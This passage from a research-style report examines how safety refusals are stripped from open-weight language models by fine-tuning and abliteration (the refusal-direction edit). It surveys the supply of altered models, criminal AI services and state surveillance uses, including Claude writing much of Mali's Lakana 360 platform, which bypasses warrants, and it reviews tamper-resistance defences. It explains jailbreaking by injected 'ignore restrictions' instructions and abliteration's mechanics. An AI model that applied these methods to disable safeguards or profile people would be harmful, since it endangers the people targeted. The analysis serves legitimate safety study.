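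Providers are also more likely to identify careless users. One of the religious-affairs users told Claude about his job in state information security, and the official in OpenAI's case wrote down what his colleagues were doing. A more discreet official might have asked for the same dossier in neutral terms without attracting attention. Providers can't see work that people do entirely on their own machines, so the reports can't show whether guarded models attract more or less of this work than unguarded ones.

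Other sources fill few of these gaps. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) explain in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* that targeted communities often face serious risks when they report abuse, and that governments and companies reveal little about how they use AI. Citizen Lab's commentary drew all its cases from Anthropic's report, so it adds interpretation but no independent evidence that the events happened.

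Outsiders can't inspect the conversations either. After an earlier report on hacking, China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner. Outside sources support parts of the record. The S2T product closely matched the brochure that Forbidden Stories had obtained. OpenAI's user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, and Lyngaas notes that a Voice of America article had documented false rumours of the dissident's death in 2023. Anthropic's admissions that its safeguards failed are also fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent them.

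Harm to the people in the dossiers is the least documented aspect of these cases. The Citizen Lab researchers point out that Anthropic's report doesn't show that any of the reconnaissance led to a physical attack. A provider can't track a dossier once the user copies it out of the chat, and Anthropic doesn't report what happened to the 10 people named in Claude's guidance.

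## Why refusals can be removed from open-weight models

Of the four safeguards a provider can put on a model, only refusal training remains in a downloaded copy. It is also easy to undo, because safety training mostly stops a model from using an ability rather than removing it. A model that refuses to find out where Dana Whitlock lives still has the skills to do it.

### Early fine-tuning experiments

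Much of the early evidence came from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. They gave the requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest chat version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

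| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful ones | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | A large harmless collection | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 | 10 harmful ones | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 | 100 harmful ones | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 | A large harmless collection | 0.3% | 16.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20, whereas developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe.

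Ten examples can't teach a model the contents of hundreds of different answers, and none of the ten overlapped with the test requests, so the models must already have had most of what they needed to answer. But the scores don't show that the answers would have worked. GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the rules, so fluent but mistaken instructions could presumably score a 5.

Even training on a harmless collection of ordinary questions and answers weakened the refusals. A hospital that adapted an open-weight model to its own paperwork could therefore weaken the model's refusals unintentionally. Qi's team suggests that the new training may erase part of what the model learned earlier, or that training a model to be more helpful may work against training it to avoid harm.

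GPT-3.5 Turbo was not an open-weight model, so customers sent their examples to OpenAI, which fine-tuned the model on its own servers. The researchers told OpenAI about the problem before they published. OpenAI could then screen the examples more strictly, which Meta could not do for downloaded copies of Llama 2.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) cites three other groups that undid safety training by fine-tuning in 2023. Two of them found that the models kept nearly all of their general ability.

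### The first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) later offered an explanation for why so few examples are enough. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training acts mainly on how a reply begins. When they gave the Llama 2 chat model the same 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its replies started with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

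The researchers then tested the version of Llama 2 that Meta had not yet trained for safety. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening cut the rate for the equivalent version of Google's Gemma from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary writing, people who apologise for being unable to help rarely go on to help, and a model learns this pattern before safety training.

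Safety training can therefore produce refusals just by making an apology the most likely opening, because the rest of the refusal follows from it. The researchers compared each model with and without safety training on harmful answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and found that the two versions differed mostly in the first few tokens. When the researchers started the safety-trained models partway into a harmful answer, past the point where the apology would have come, the share of harmful replies rose from almost nothing to more than half.

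The usual training methods do little to correct this. People who write example replies are unlikely to write one that starts to explain how to commit a burglary and then refuses. Later in training, the reward model scores replies that the language model has produced. Once those nearly always begin with an apology, there are hardly any bad continuations left to penalise.

If a refusal depends on its first few words, fine-tuning can remove it by changing only those words. In one test on Llama 2, six small updates to the weights raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's output changed most at the start of the reply.

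More recent work qualifies this account. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity can reveal that a reply is harmful even while the model keeps writing it, and that the signal gets clearer as the reply goes on. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced a training method that made unsafe text less likely well beyond the opening. Between the 20th and 100th fragments, its effect was 2.7 times as strong as that of a standard method. So the shallowness comes at least partly from how developers train models, and they can reduce it.

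### Refusal as a direction

Arditi's team studied the model's internal calculations. While a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each fragment and updates that list at every stage of the calculation. Real lists have thousands of entries, but an example with two is enough to show the idea.

Suppose that the activations for requests a model refuses average out at (4, 5), and those for requests it accepts at (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4). Dividing both numbers by 5, the length of that arrow, gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 that points from "accepted" towards "refused". This is the refusal direction. To score a new activation, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

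- (5, 5) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7
- (2, −1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4

In this toy model, a request that produces the activation (5, 5) will probably get a refusal, and one that produces (2, −1) will probably get an answer.

Arditi and colleagues found a direction of this kind in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Suppressing the component along this direction suppressed refusal. When the team instead strengthened the component during harmless requests, a Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". If the component were only a by-product of refusing, strengthening it would not cause refusals.

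Abliteration makes the suppression permanent by editing the weights. Unlike fine-tuning, it involves no further training, and Arditi's team put the cost for a model with 70 billion weights at less than $5. They acknowledged that publishing the finding made refusals slightly easier to remove, but argued that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, since people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. They also argued that policymakers needed to know how fragile the safeguards were.

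The same component helps explain some failures in unedited models. In a small Qwen model, a string of apparent nonsense that got harmful requests past the refusals also lowered the component to roughly its level for harmless requests. Gupta's team also found that the component was weaker in most of the models they tested when tools were available.

Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof and said that their way of choosing the direction was probably not the best one. They were also unsure what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing it, but the underlying concept could be harm, danger, or something with no simple name.

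### More than one direction

Later researchers found that a single direction leaves out much of how refusal works. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal instead of calculating one from averages, and they found many. Some formed cones, sets of directions fanning out from one point, in which every direction controlled refusal. Others were independent of one another, so interfering with one did not affect the others.

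Refusals also differ by subject. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three open-weight models with about 7 to 9 billion weights each. These included refusals involving crime, hate speech, questions with missing information, and tasks the model could not do. Each kind had its own direction. Typical pairs of directions in the Gemma model scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means that they are the same and 0 means that they are unrelated.

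Yet the 11 directions had much the same effect. Strengthening almost any of them made the models refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording, with one producing moral objections and another terse statements of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a similar effect in one of the same models, which already declined to answer certain questions about itself. When the researchers added the direction for harmful content, the model still declined these questions but used the language of a safety warning.

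In Joad and colleagues' mixed test, suppressing the direction for one kind of refusal usually reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals. Suppressing a component drawn from all 11 kinds reversed between 70% and 87% of them, depending on the model. Refusal therefore has a complicated structure, but that gives limited protection because much of it depends on a shared component. They don't claim that this holds for much larger models, which may have more redundant ways of refusing.

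*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that three open-weight models had one internal signal for whether a request was harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Some harmful requests that the models accepted still registered as harmful, and some harmless requests that they refused still registered as harmless. This finding bears on whether safety training changes a model's abilities or only its behavior.

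To show that the harm signal and the refusal signal do different things, the researchers gave the model harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights in my room", and asked whether they could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" if they could and "No" if they couldn't, and it normally answered "No". Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as dangerous. Strengthening the refusal signal mostly left the answer at "No", which can also express refusal.

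Zhao's team then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm signal hardly changed. This is some of the most direct evidence that removing refusals changes how a model responds to harmful requests but leaves most of what it has learned intact. A provider could use the remaining signal as a filter on its own servers, and in several of the team's tests it worked better than a separate filter model.

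### Side effects on ability and judgement

Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusals did very little damage to models' performance on standard tests. Severe damage would have given some protection to people whose personal information someone wants to compile. The edited version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge and 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 79.9% and 91.2% for the original. Only two of the 13 models showed changes clearly larger than chance on any such test.

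The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into repeating myths and misconceptions. Scores on it fell consistently, for example from 61.8% to 59.5% for the same Llama model. Arditi's team points out that the test includes categories such as conspiracies and stereotypes, where a careful answer resembles a refusal. Part of the loss seems to come from a poor choice of direction, since it was about 40% smaller on average when Wollschläger and colleagues used the directions they had searched for.

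Exam questions may not reveal whether abliteration changes a model's judgement. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such a change using a task with nothing to refuse. Each week for 18 weeks, the original and abliterated versions of two open-weight models, a Gemma and a Qwen, received identical briefings and predicted whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall. This produced 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of abliteration.

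The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The market mostly rose during those weeks, but the gap also appeared in the weeks when it fell. Each model also had to write a sentence criticizing its own decision, and the abliterated versions used fewer words of doubt in these sentences. For Qwen, the number fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words.

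On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in the abliterated Qwen and fell by 0.008 in the abliterated Gemma, a tiny but consistent drop. Removing refusals therefore did not simply make the models bolder. None of the four versions predicted the market with any skill, so the edit changed the models' tendencies without making them better or worse at the task.

The increase in optimism is the best supported of these results, because Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data. The findings about doubt came from exploring the data afterwards. Both abliterated models came from the same source, and the study used one task in one language, so other edits could have different effects.

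These results could matter for dossiers, because a system like the one Lermen's team built would name more of the wrong people if abliteration raised the model's confidence ratings without improving its matches. However, predicting share prices is very different from matching accounts, which Fafuła did not test.

### Whether removal is getting harder

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases of several open-weight models in November and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

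How a developer builds safety into a model seems to affect how easily its refusals can be removed. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one model that had been made safe in different ways. Versions that relied on a single kind of safety training lost many of their refusals, while the version that combined several kinds, starting with the text it first learned from, kept most of them. The model had only 1.7 billion weights and the test only 100 requests, half of them harmless, so the result may not carry over to the large models people would choose for difficult work.

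In the same study, a model from the Qwen3 family lost no refusals. That resistance may have been specific to the experiment. Before the stock-market task, Fafuła asked each model a few sensitive questions, and the abliterated versions, including one from the Qwen3 family, refused no more than 17% of the time.

Some developers now plan for refusals being removed. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) accepts that removing refusals leaves much of a model's ability accessible, and trains models to give unreliable answers once their refusals are gone.

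### Requests about people

Almost all of this evidence concerns weapons, crime, hate speech and similar subjects. Literature searches found no study that removed a model's refusals and then measured how it responded to requests for a dossier on a person. The case that removal works for these requests is therefore based on evidence about other kinds of requests.

These studies can leave out privacy because models don't refuse privacy-violating requests reliably enough to study. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) started with 11 categories of harmful request and kept the seven that models refused more than 80% of the time, which don't include privacy.

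Requests about personal information leave a recognisable trace inside a model. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple program to sort harmful requests into ten categories using only a model's internal activity. Given one request from the privacy category and one from outside it, the program would give the first a higher privacy score about 96% of the time. Joad's 11 kinds of refusal were also distinguishable, but they still shared a core that researchers could suppress. The wording of privacy refusals suggests that they share this core too. In an example from *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, the refusal of a privacy request begins with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", much like the refusals of requests for sexual content and expert advice shown beside it. Privacy refusals are probably not much harder to remove than the others, but nobody appears to have checked.

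The closest experiment concerns a different kind of privacy. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, studied how well assistants with access to their users' emails, calendars and files judge what they may share and with whom. They fine-tuned six models, one of them open-weight, on office tasks in which the assistant used any file it could reach without asking permission. None of the training examples violated anyone's privacy. On a test of 493 situations in which an assistant could reveal too much, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 70% relative to its original level. Accuracy hardly changed when the examples showed the assistant asking permission first.

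Ordinary data had a smaller effect in the same direction. Fine-tuning two of the models on real customer-service conversations lowered their accuracy on the privacy test by 17% to 19%, and emotionally supportive conversations lowered it by 20% to 24%. Mathematics problems made almost no difference. The models' scores on a standard test of harmful requests changed by no more than 2%, so a company that fine-tuned a model to answer customers and ran only that test would miss the drop in privacy accuracy.

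Goel's experiments measured discretion with a user's own data rather than refusal to investigate a stranger. But they show that a model's handling of personal information can get worse while it still refuses other requests, so a general refusal score is a poor guide to how it will treat a request about Dana. The effect also depends on the model and the data. According to *Decomposed Trust* (2025), fine-tuning Llama 2 on mathematics or programming made it more likely to repeat personal details from earlier in a conversation in some settings and less likely in others.

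For some tasks, open-weight models may have few refusals to remove. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested how models that can interpret images extract and combine personal information about individuals. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused a moderate to high share of the English tasks, while the unaltered open-weight Qwen3-VL models seldom refused in most categories.

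## Who supplies and uses models without guardrails

Removing a model's refusals used to take time and expertise, but free software now automates most of the process. People who don't want to run the software can download a model that someone else has already altered.

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, checked how easy it had become to remove a model's guardrails. According to the Financial Times article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the reporters used a free tool called Heretic to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 of its guardrails in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details. The tests described in the article covered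 weapons, malware and child exploitation, and none involved finding or profiling a person.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, told the newspaper that, by his own figures, people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called abliteration a known challenge for all open models and said it tests its models before releasing them. Meta declined to comment.

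### Counts of altered models

Estimates of how many altered models exist depend on how each source identified them. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR published by WXXI News, gives the number of models that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed as abliterated. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) used a slightly wider set of labels. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched names, labels and descriptions for a much longer list of words. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the models and training data each model came from, and used software to infer which models lacked safeguards.

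| Source | Year | Models | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2024 | About 600 | Models listed as abliterated |
| WXXI News | 2026 | More than 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | 8,608 | Entries containing words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" or "roleplay" |
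| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | 11,598 | Models that appear to lack safeguards, whether or not they ever had any |

The number of abliterated models therefore grew about tenfold in two years. The larger totals from 2025 cover more kinds of model, so they don't mean that the supply has shrunk since. Sokhansanj's search terms could pick up a model built for fantasy games that still refuses some requests. The most downloaded model that Lin's team mentions is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has more than 19 million downloads and had no moderation to remove.

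Labels such as "uncensored" are a fairly good guide to a model's behaviour, but a model with that label may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj gave a selection of models unsafe requests about election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. The unmodified models complied with 18.8% of them and the modified ones with an average of 74.1%. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as versions with 70 billion. More than half of the modified models came in a file format designed for ordinary home computers.

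### Downloads, users and purposes

Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model. As Sokhansanj explains, someone who moves to a new computer or rents a new cloud machine may download the same files again. A developer whose software fetched a model 50 times a day would account for more than 18,000 downloads a year. The 13 million downloads that Weidmann reports could therefore represent far fewer people. Downloads can also undercount users, since a company can download a model once and run it for any number of customers. Muah.AI, one of the services in the study by Lin and colleagues, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. Download counts also don't measure what people did with the models.

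Lin's team found 52 websites and 229 open-source programs built on uncensored models, and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. These mostly offered erotic role-play, storytelling, unrestricted chat, malicious code and help with hacking. Some of this was seriously harmful, including role-play about child sexual abuse. None of the study's categories involved compiling information about people, but the researchers sorted services by the functions they offered, and a general chat service could summarise somebody's posts without advertising it.

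Private use on a home computer is even harder to study. WXXI News gives a few examples, such as people on X who said they had made pornography and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives.

Some people also have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching offenders. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, said police might use one to simulate an attack. Security testers need to imitate attackers, and a guarded model can't always distinguish the imitation from a real attack.

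Local models also suit work that people would rather not send to a technology company. A lawyer may need to summarise hundreds of threatening messages from a harassment case without uploading them or having a model refuse halfway through. Dana Whitlock could give a local model her four pages and ask what a stranger might learn from them, without first proving her identity to a provider.

Weidmann's defence is partly political. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. This is a reasonable worry about states, which have other ways to get a compliant model. But public access to unrestricted models does little for someone hiding from a former partner, because the partner can get one too.

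### Hosted uncensored models

People who lack the hardware or patience to run an altered model can rent one. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, Abliteration.ai offers modified versions of models such as the open-weight GLM-5.3 through a web browser or a connection for other software. Its co-founder says the service is meant to help defenders move quickly by modelling what attackers do. Customers can add their own guardrails, but the company had not introduced robust identity checks. Wright (2026) reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that a cheaper version came out that October, days after researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about seven in ten websites.

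A related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, was among the best at naming people in the *AgentDoxx* experiments, but Wen and Li did not test Abliteration.ai's version, which might do better or worse.

Customers of a hosted service like this avoid the refusals, but they don't get the privacy of a copy on their own machine.

### Criminal services

Criminals have become more interested in open-weight models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes an analysis by the security company Bitsight of thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, while mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT fell by 8.7%. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied, and some members abliterated models themselves.

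The biggest topic on the forums was still jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a guarded model answers something it would normally refuse. Discussion of it grew by about three quarters. Forum posts reflect interest but don't show how many crimes involved either method.

Sellers often misdescribe their products. The table shows what researchers or the companies involved have established about five services that promise few or no restrictions.

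| Service | Model behind it | How well established | Research on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration.ai | Altered open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 | The company offers them openly | No test reported |
| Luciferus | Qwen, an open-weight family | Researchers have low confidence | No test reported |
| Kriminal | Mainly Grok, on xAI's servers | The site's own code names its suppliers | Advertises dossiers; no test reported |
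| Xanthorox | Google's hosted models, at least in part | Google confirmed the access | Failed when tested |
| Recent WormGPT versions | Often Grok or Mixtral | Security researchers' analysis | No test reported |

Luciferus, a paid AI service, appeared in August 2026 on a hacking forum called Exploit. The seller claimed to have built a model with 120 billion weights and offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the security company Sophos couldn't verify the claim and thinks the service may be built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Plans cost between $22 and $75 a month, and prices differed between the forum and the seller's website. Sophos used the cheapest plan to ask for a program that controls someone else's computer remotely, and received code, which the researchers did not run.

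Kriminal ran on other companies' models, although its seller made a similar promise, writing on a cybercrime network that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes a list of suppliers that researchers found in the website's code, with xAI's Grok as the main model for all chats. The site reached two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. It also offered Claude for long documents, though the researchers couldn't tell from the code how the seller got access. The site added hidden instructions to each request, telling the models to ignore their restrictions.

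Kriminal used some open-weight models, but the code listed them under their ordinary names, with no sign that anyone had altered their weights. Its seller relied on jailbreaking and on other companies' servers. xAI could cut off Kriminal's account, but Alibaba couldn't do anything to a copy of Qwen that the Luciferus seller had already downloaded, and Luciferus doesn't use a jailbreak that a provider could block.

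Other services rely on existing models more than they claimed. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), recent tools sold under the WormGPT name are often simple interfaces to Grok or to Mixtral, an open-weight model, with instructions added to get around the guardrails. ReliaQuest found that most criminals on the forums it reviewed jailbroke commercial models or switched to uncensored open-weight ones rather than trying to build their own AI systems, because adapting an existing model is cheaper and more reliable.

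Some sellers also offer stolen or discounted access to guarded models. In The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), researchers at the identity company Okta describe a service that resold Claude for 5% to 15% of the official price by exploiting free credits for new cloud accounts. An exposed page showed 872 active users. Some may have wanted a cheap programming assistant, or lived where Claude is unavailable. Customers still faced Claude's refusals, and the seller could read everything they typed. They accepted both, which suggests that people often prefer a better model with guardrails to a weaker one without them.

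### Advertised dossiers and what researchers have seen

Kriminal comes closest to a documented criminal service for compiling dossiers. ThreatDown found "OSINT dossiers" (open-source intelligence, or research using public sources) on its price list for $0.55 to $0.90 each. The service also had a working web search tool, which it would need to compile them.

The price is plausible, since AutoProfiler cost about the same per Twitter user. But ThreatDown doesn't report buying a dossier, so there is no evidence that Kriminal's dossiers were accurate or that anyone received one. If they work, they probably show that a hosted model has weak guardrails rather than that altered weights are dangerous. Grok had already given Futurism's reporters private people's home addresses without any jailbreak.

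In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo describe trying to look people up with Xanthorox, whose developer charged $300 a month and claimed to run custom models on his own servers. They found that it couldn't reach the internet, so it had no current information about individuals or companies. An option to turn on web access only produced an error message. They suspect the developer avoided web browsing because Google might have noticed suspicious searches on its own systems. A seller with a local model wouldn't have to worry about that, but would still need to pay for and connect a search tool.

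Rapid7 says criminals now use AI to speed up routine jobs such as profiling targets, drafting fraudulent emails and sorting stolen data, but it does not link the profiling specifically to altered models. Of the five services in the table, the only one known to advertise dossiers runs mainly on a hosted model, and no researcher has reported seeing any of the five produce a dossier.

The security group Cisco Talos analysed prompt logs and other files that criminals had left behind. One Spanish-speaking hacker wanted to break into small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When a guarded model refused to help, he switched to an uncensored one, and his agent went on to copy a database of more than 1,300 users from one app. Stolen databases can be used to compile dossiers, as they were for fafsearch, but Talos doesn't report that this one was.

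Most of the criminals in the Talos study didn't need to switch to a model without guardrails, because they could often get help from a guarded one by claiming that they owned the target computers or had permission to test them.

### A national surveillance platform in Mali

The most detailed account of a state using a language model on its own machines comes from Anthropic. In 2026 the company found that a Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, was building a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls.

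An intelligence officer using the platform can choose any phone number and have a language model write a dossier on the person who uses it. The platform can also recognise someone's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. It can match people against the national biometric registry and keep watch lists tied to particular places.

Malian law requires the authorities to get a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around this requirement. The dossier component originally required a warrant, but at the operator's request the finished version had that check turned off by default and kept data indefinitely. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists, opposition figures and members of civil society groups, so such a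 dossier could endanger its subject.

Claude designed and wrote much of the software, but a model running on the customer's own machines wrote the dossiers. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but acknowledges that the ban did not affect the platform already in use. The intelligence service has no Claude account to ban, and Anthropic has no record of the phone numbers the service's officers enter.

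Anthropic doesn't name the local model or report that anyone had removed its refusals. Removing them may not have been necessary, because the platform gives the model call records and asks for a report, which closely resembles the summarising that OpenAI, for example, generally allows. This is an inference from how refusals usually work, since no outsider has tested the platform.

### Chinese police and Geedge

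Several reports describe this kind of use in China, but they give fewer details. Business Standard cites experts and government officials who say that Chinese police, the Public Security Bureaus, have been racing to use DeepSeek for predictive policing, which tries to forecast who will cause trouble. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a bureau can run one on its own servers. The newspaper doesn't describe a particular system or say whether the police altered the model.

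State-linked hackers also run models on computers they have broken into. LB.ua's *FT* (2026) reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times about one case involving a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. In such attacks, hackers install a model on a company's cloud servers and leave the company to pay for the computing. The report doesn't identify the model or explain what the group used it for.

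Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system of internet censorship and surveillance. A leak of about 100,000 of its documents showed that it had exported its software to countries including Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan. According to Vanderbilt University researchers who studied the documents, Geedge was working in early 2024 on behavioural profiles that combined telecommunications, social media and location data. AI models would then classify people and pick out those who might become a political risk, possibly before they had done anything.

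The work still appears to be at the research stage. US officials told the newspaper that Geedge has enough graphics processors for its current products, but would probably need more advanced chips than China can obtain for the full predictive system. Adding intercepted phone calls or surveillance video would use up its computing power sooner. The officials' government restricted China's access to those chips, so they have an interest in saying the restrictions work, but their technical point is reasonable.

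A state that wants to watch everybody needs far more computing power than one that wants a dossier on request, and removing a model's refusals doesn't provide it. At AutoProfiler's speed of about 30 seconds per person, one copy running day and night could produce about 2,880 profiles a day, which is probably plenty for an agency that looks up one suspect at a time. Profiling the users of 25 million SIM cards once would take that copy almost 24 years, and a predictive system would have to keep updating every profile. These figures are rough, and the real ones could be quite different, because phone records differ from tweets and hardware varies.

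States probably keep much of what they do secret. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 investigation focused on the United Kingdom, had to rely on leaks, procurement documents and officials' public statements. The group concluded that intelligence agencies are likely using AI to map relationships, track movements and identify targets, with almost no transparency about how.

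### What removal adds for a stalker, a criminal and a state

Running a model locally already avoids the provider's other safeguards, so altering the weights serves only to remove the model's own refusals. How useful this is depends on who does it, but few cases are documented, so most of the comparison between users is inference.

A lone stalker probably gains the most from removing refusals. The man looking for Dana may have little technical skill and no colleagues, and an unaltered model might refuse his requests even when it runs on his own laptop. An altered model would probably comply, and he could ask about her repeatedly without any company noticing a pattern. Hunter told NPR that some abliterated models respond to dangerous plans with cheerful encouragement, which he thinks could push an isolated person further.

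Dana is a private person, so a downloaded model is unlikely to have learned her address in training. The man would still have to connect a search tool or find her four pages himself. The altered model would help him most in connecting her running nickname to her name, but even there its advantage over a guarded model is uncertain, because guarded agents made similar connections for Li and for Lermen's team.

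Criminals who already know how to get around refusals gain reliability more than new abilities from running their own altered model. Providers keep closing the accounts they use, and according to LB.ua, some sellers of stolen access promise free replacements for blocked accounts. A gang with its own model doesn't need replacements, and it can process stolen records without showing them to a provider. It gives up some quality, though perhaps less than before. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to WXXI News. Fraud can tolerate many wrong guesses, so an older model may be good enough for it.

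States have the least need to remove refusals, because they have other ways to get a model that will do the work. An unaltered model may comply, particularly if officials describe the task as summarising files. A government can also fine-tune a model on its own paperwork, which may weaken the refusals as a side effect. Large states can train their own models. The Hacker News cites a Reuters report that Chinese military researchers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help train domestic systems.

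Open weights mainly allow a state to work unobserved. The Chinese and Iranian units that used Claude lost their accounts and exposed their methods to Anthropic, which would not have happened if they had run a model on their own servers. This matters most to governments without an AI industry. Mali's intelligence service had a local model to write its dossiers, but the platform's designer still relied on Claude for the engineering, which is how Anthropic found out about it. If open-weight models become good enough at programming to do the engineering too, a similar project could go ahead without any AI company finding out.

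## What can still restrain misuse when refusals can be removed

A developer who publishes a model's weights has to build in any protection before release, because nobody can recall the copies. Researchers have tried training models to resist alteration, building safety into the earliest stage of training, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and making altered models give wrong answers. Most of this work concerns weapons and other crimes, and much of it is poorly suited to preventing models from compiling dossiers. Other limits work outside the model, by restricting the data a profiler needs or the supply of altered models.

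### Training a model to withstand alteration

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals survive later changes to the weights. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make those attacks less effective.

Developers of these defences often report that a model resisted fine-tuning on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack them, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, each one small update to the weights. Even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

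*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests many models and defences against the same attacks. The researchers altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. A scoring program rated the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly they complied. The researchers excluded attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, since a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. For every model, at least one of the remaining attacks produced a compliance score above 0.74.

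Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 with added defences. The most resistant, trained with a method called TAR, had a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, so few people would choose to download it.

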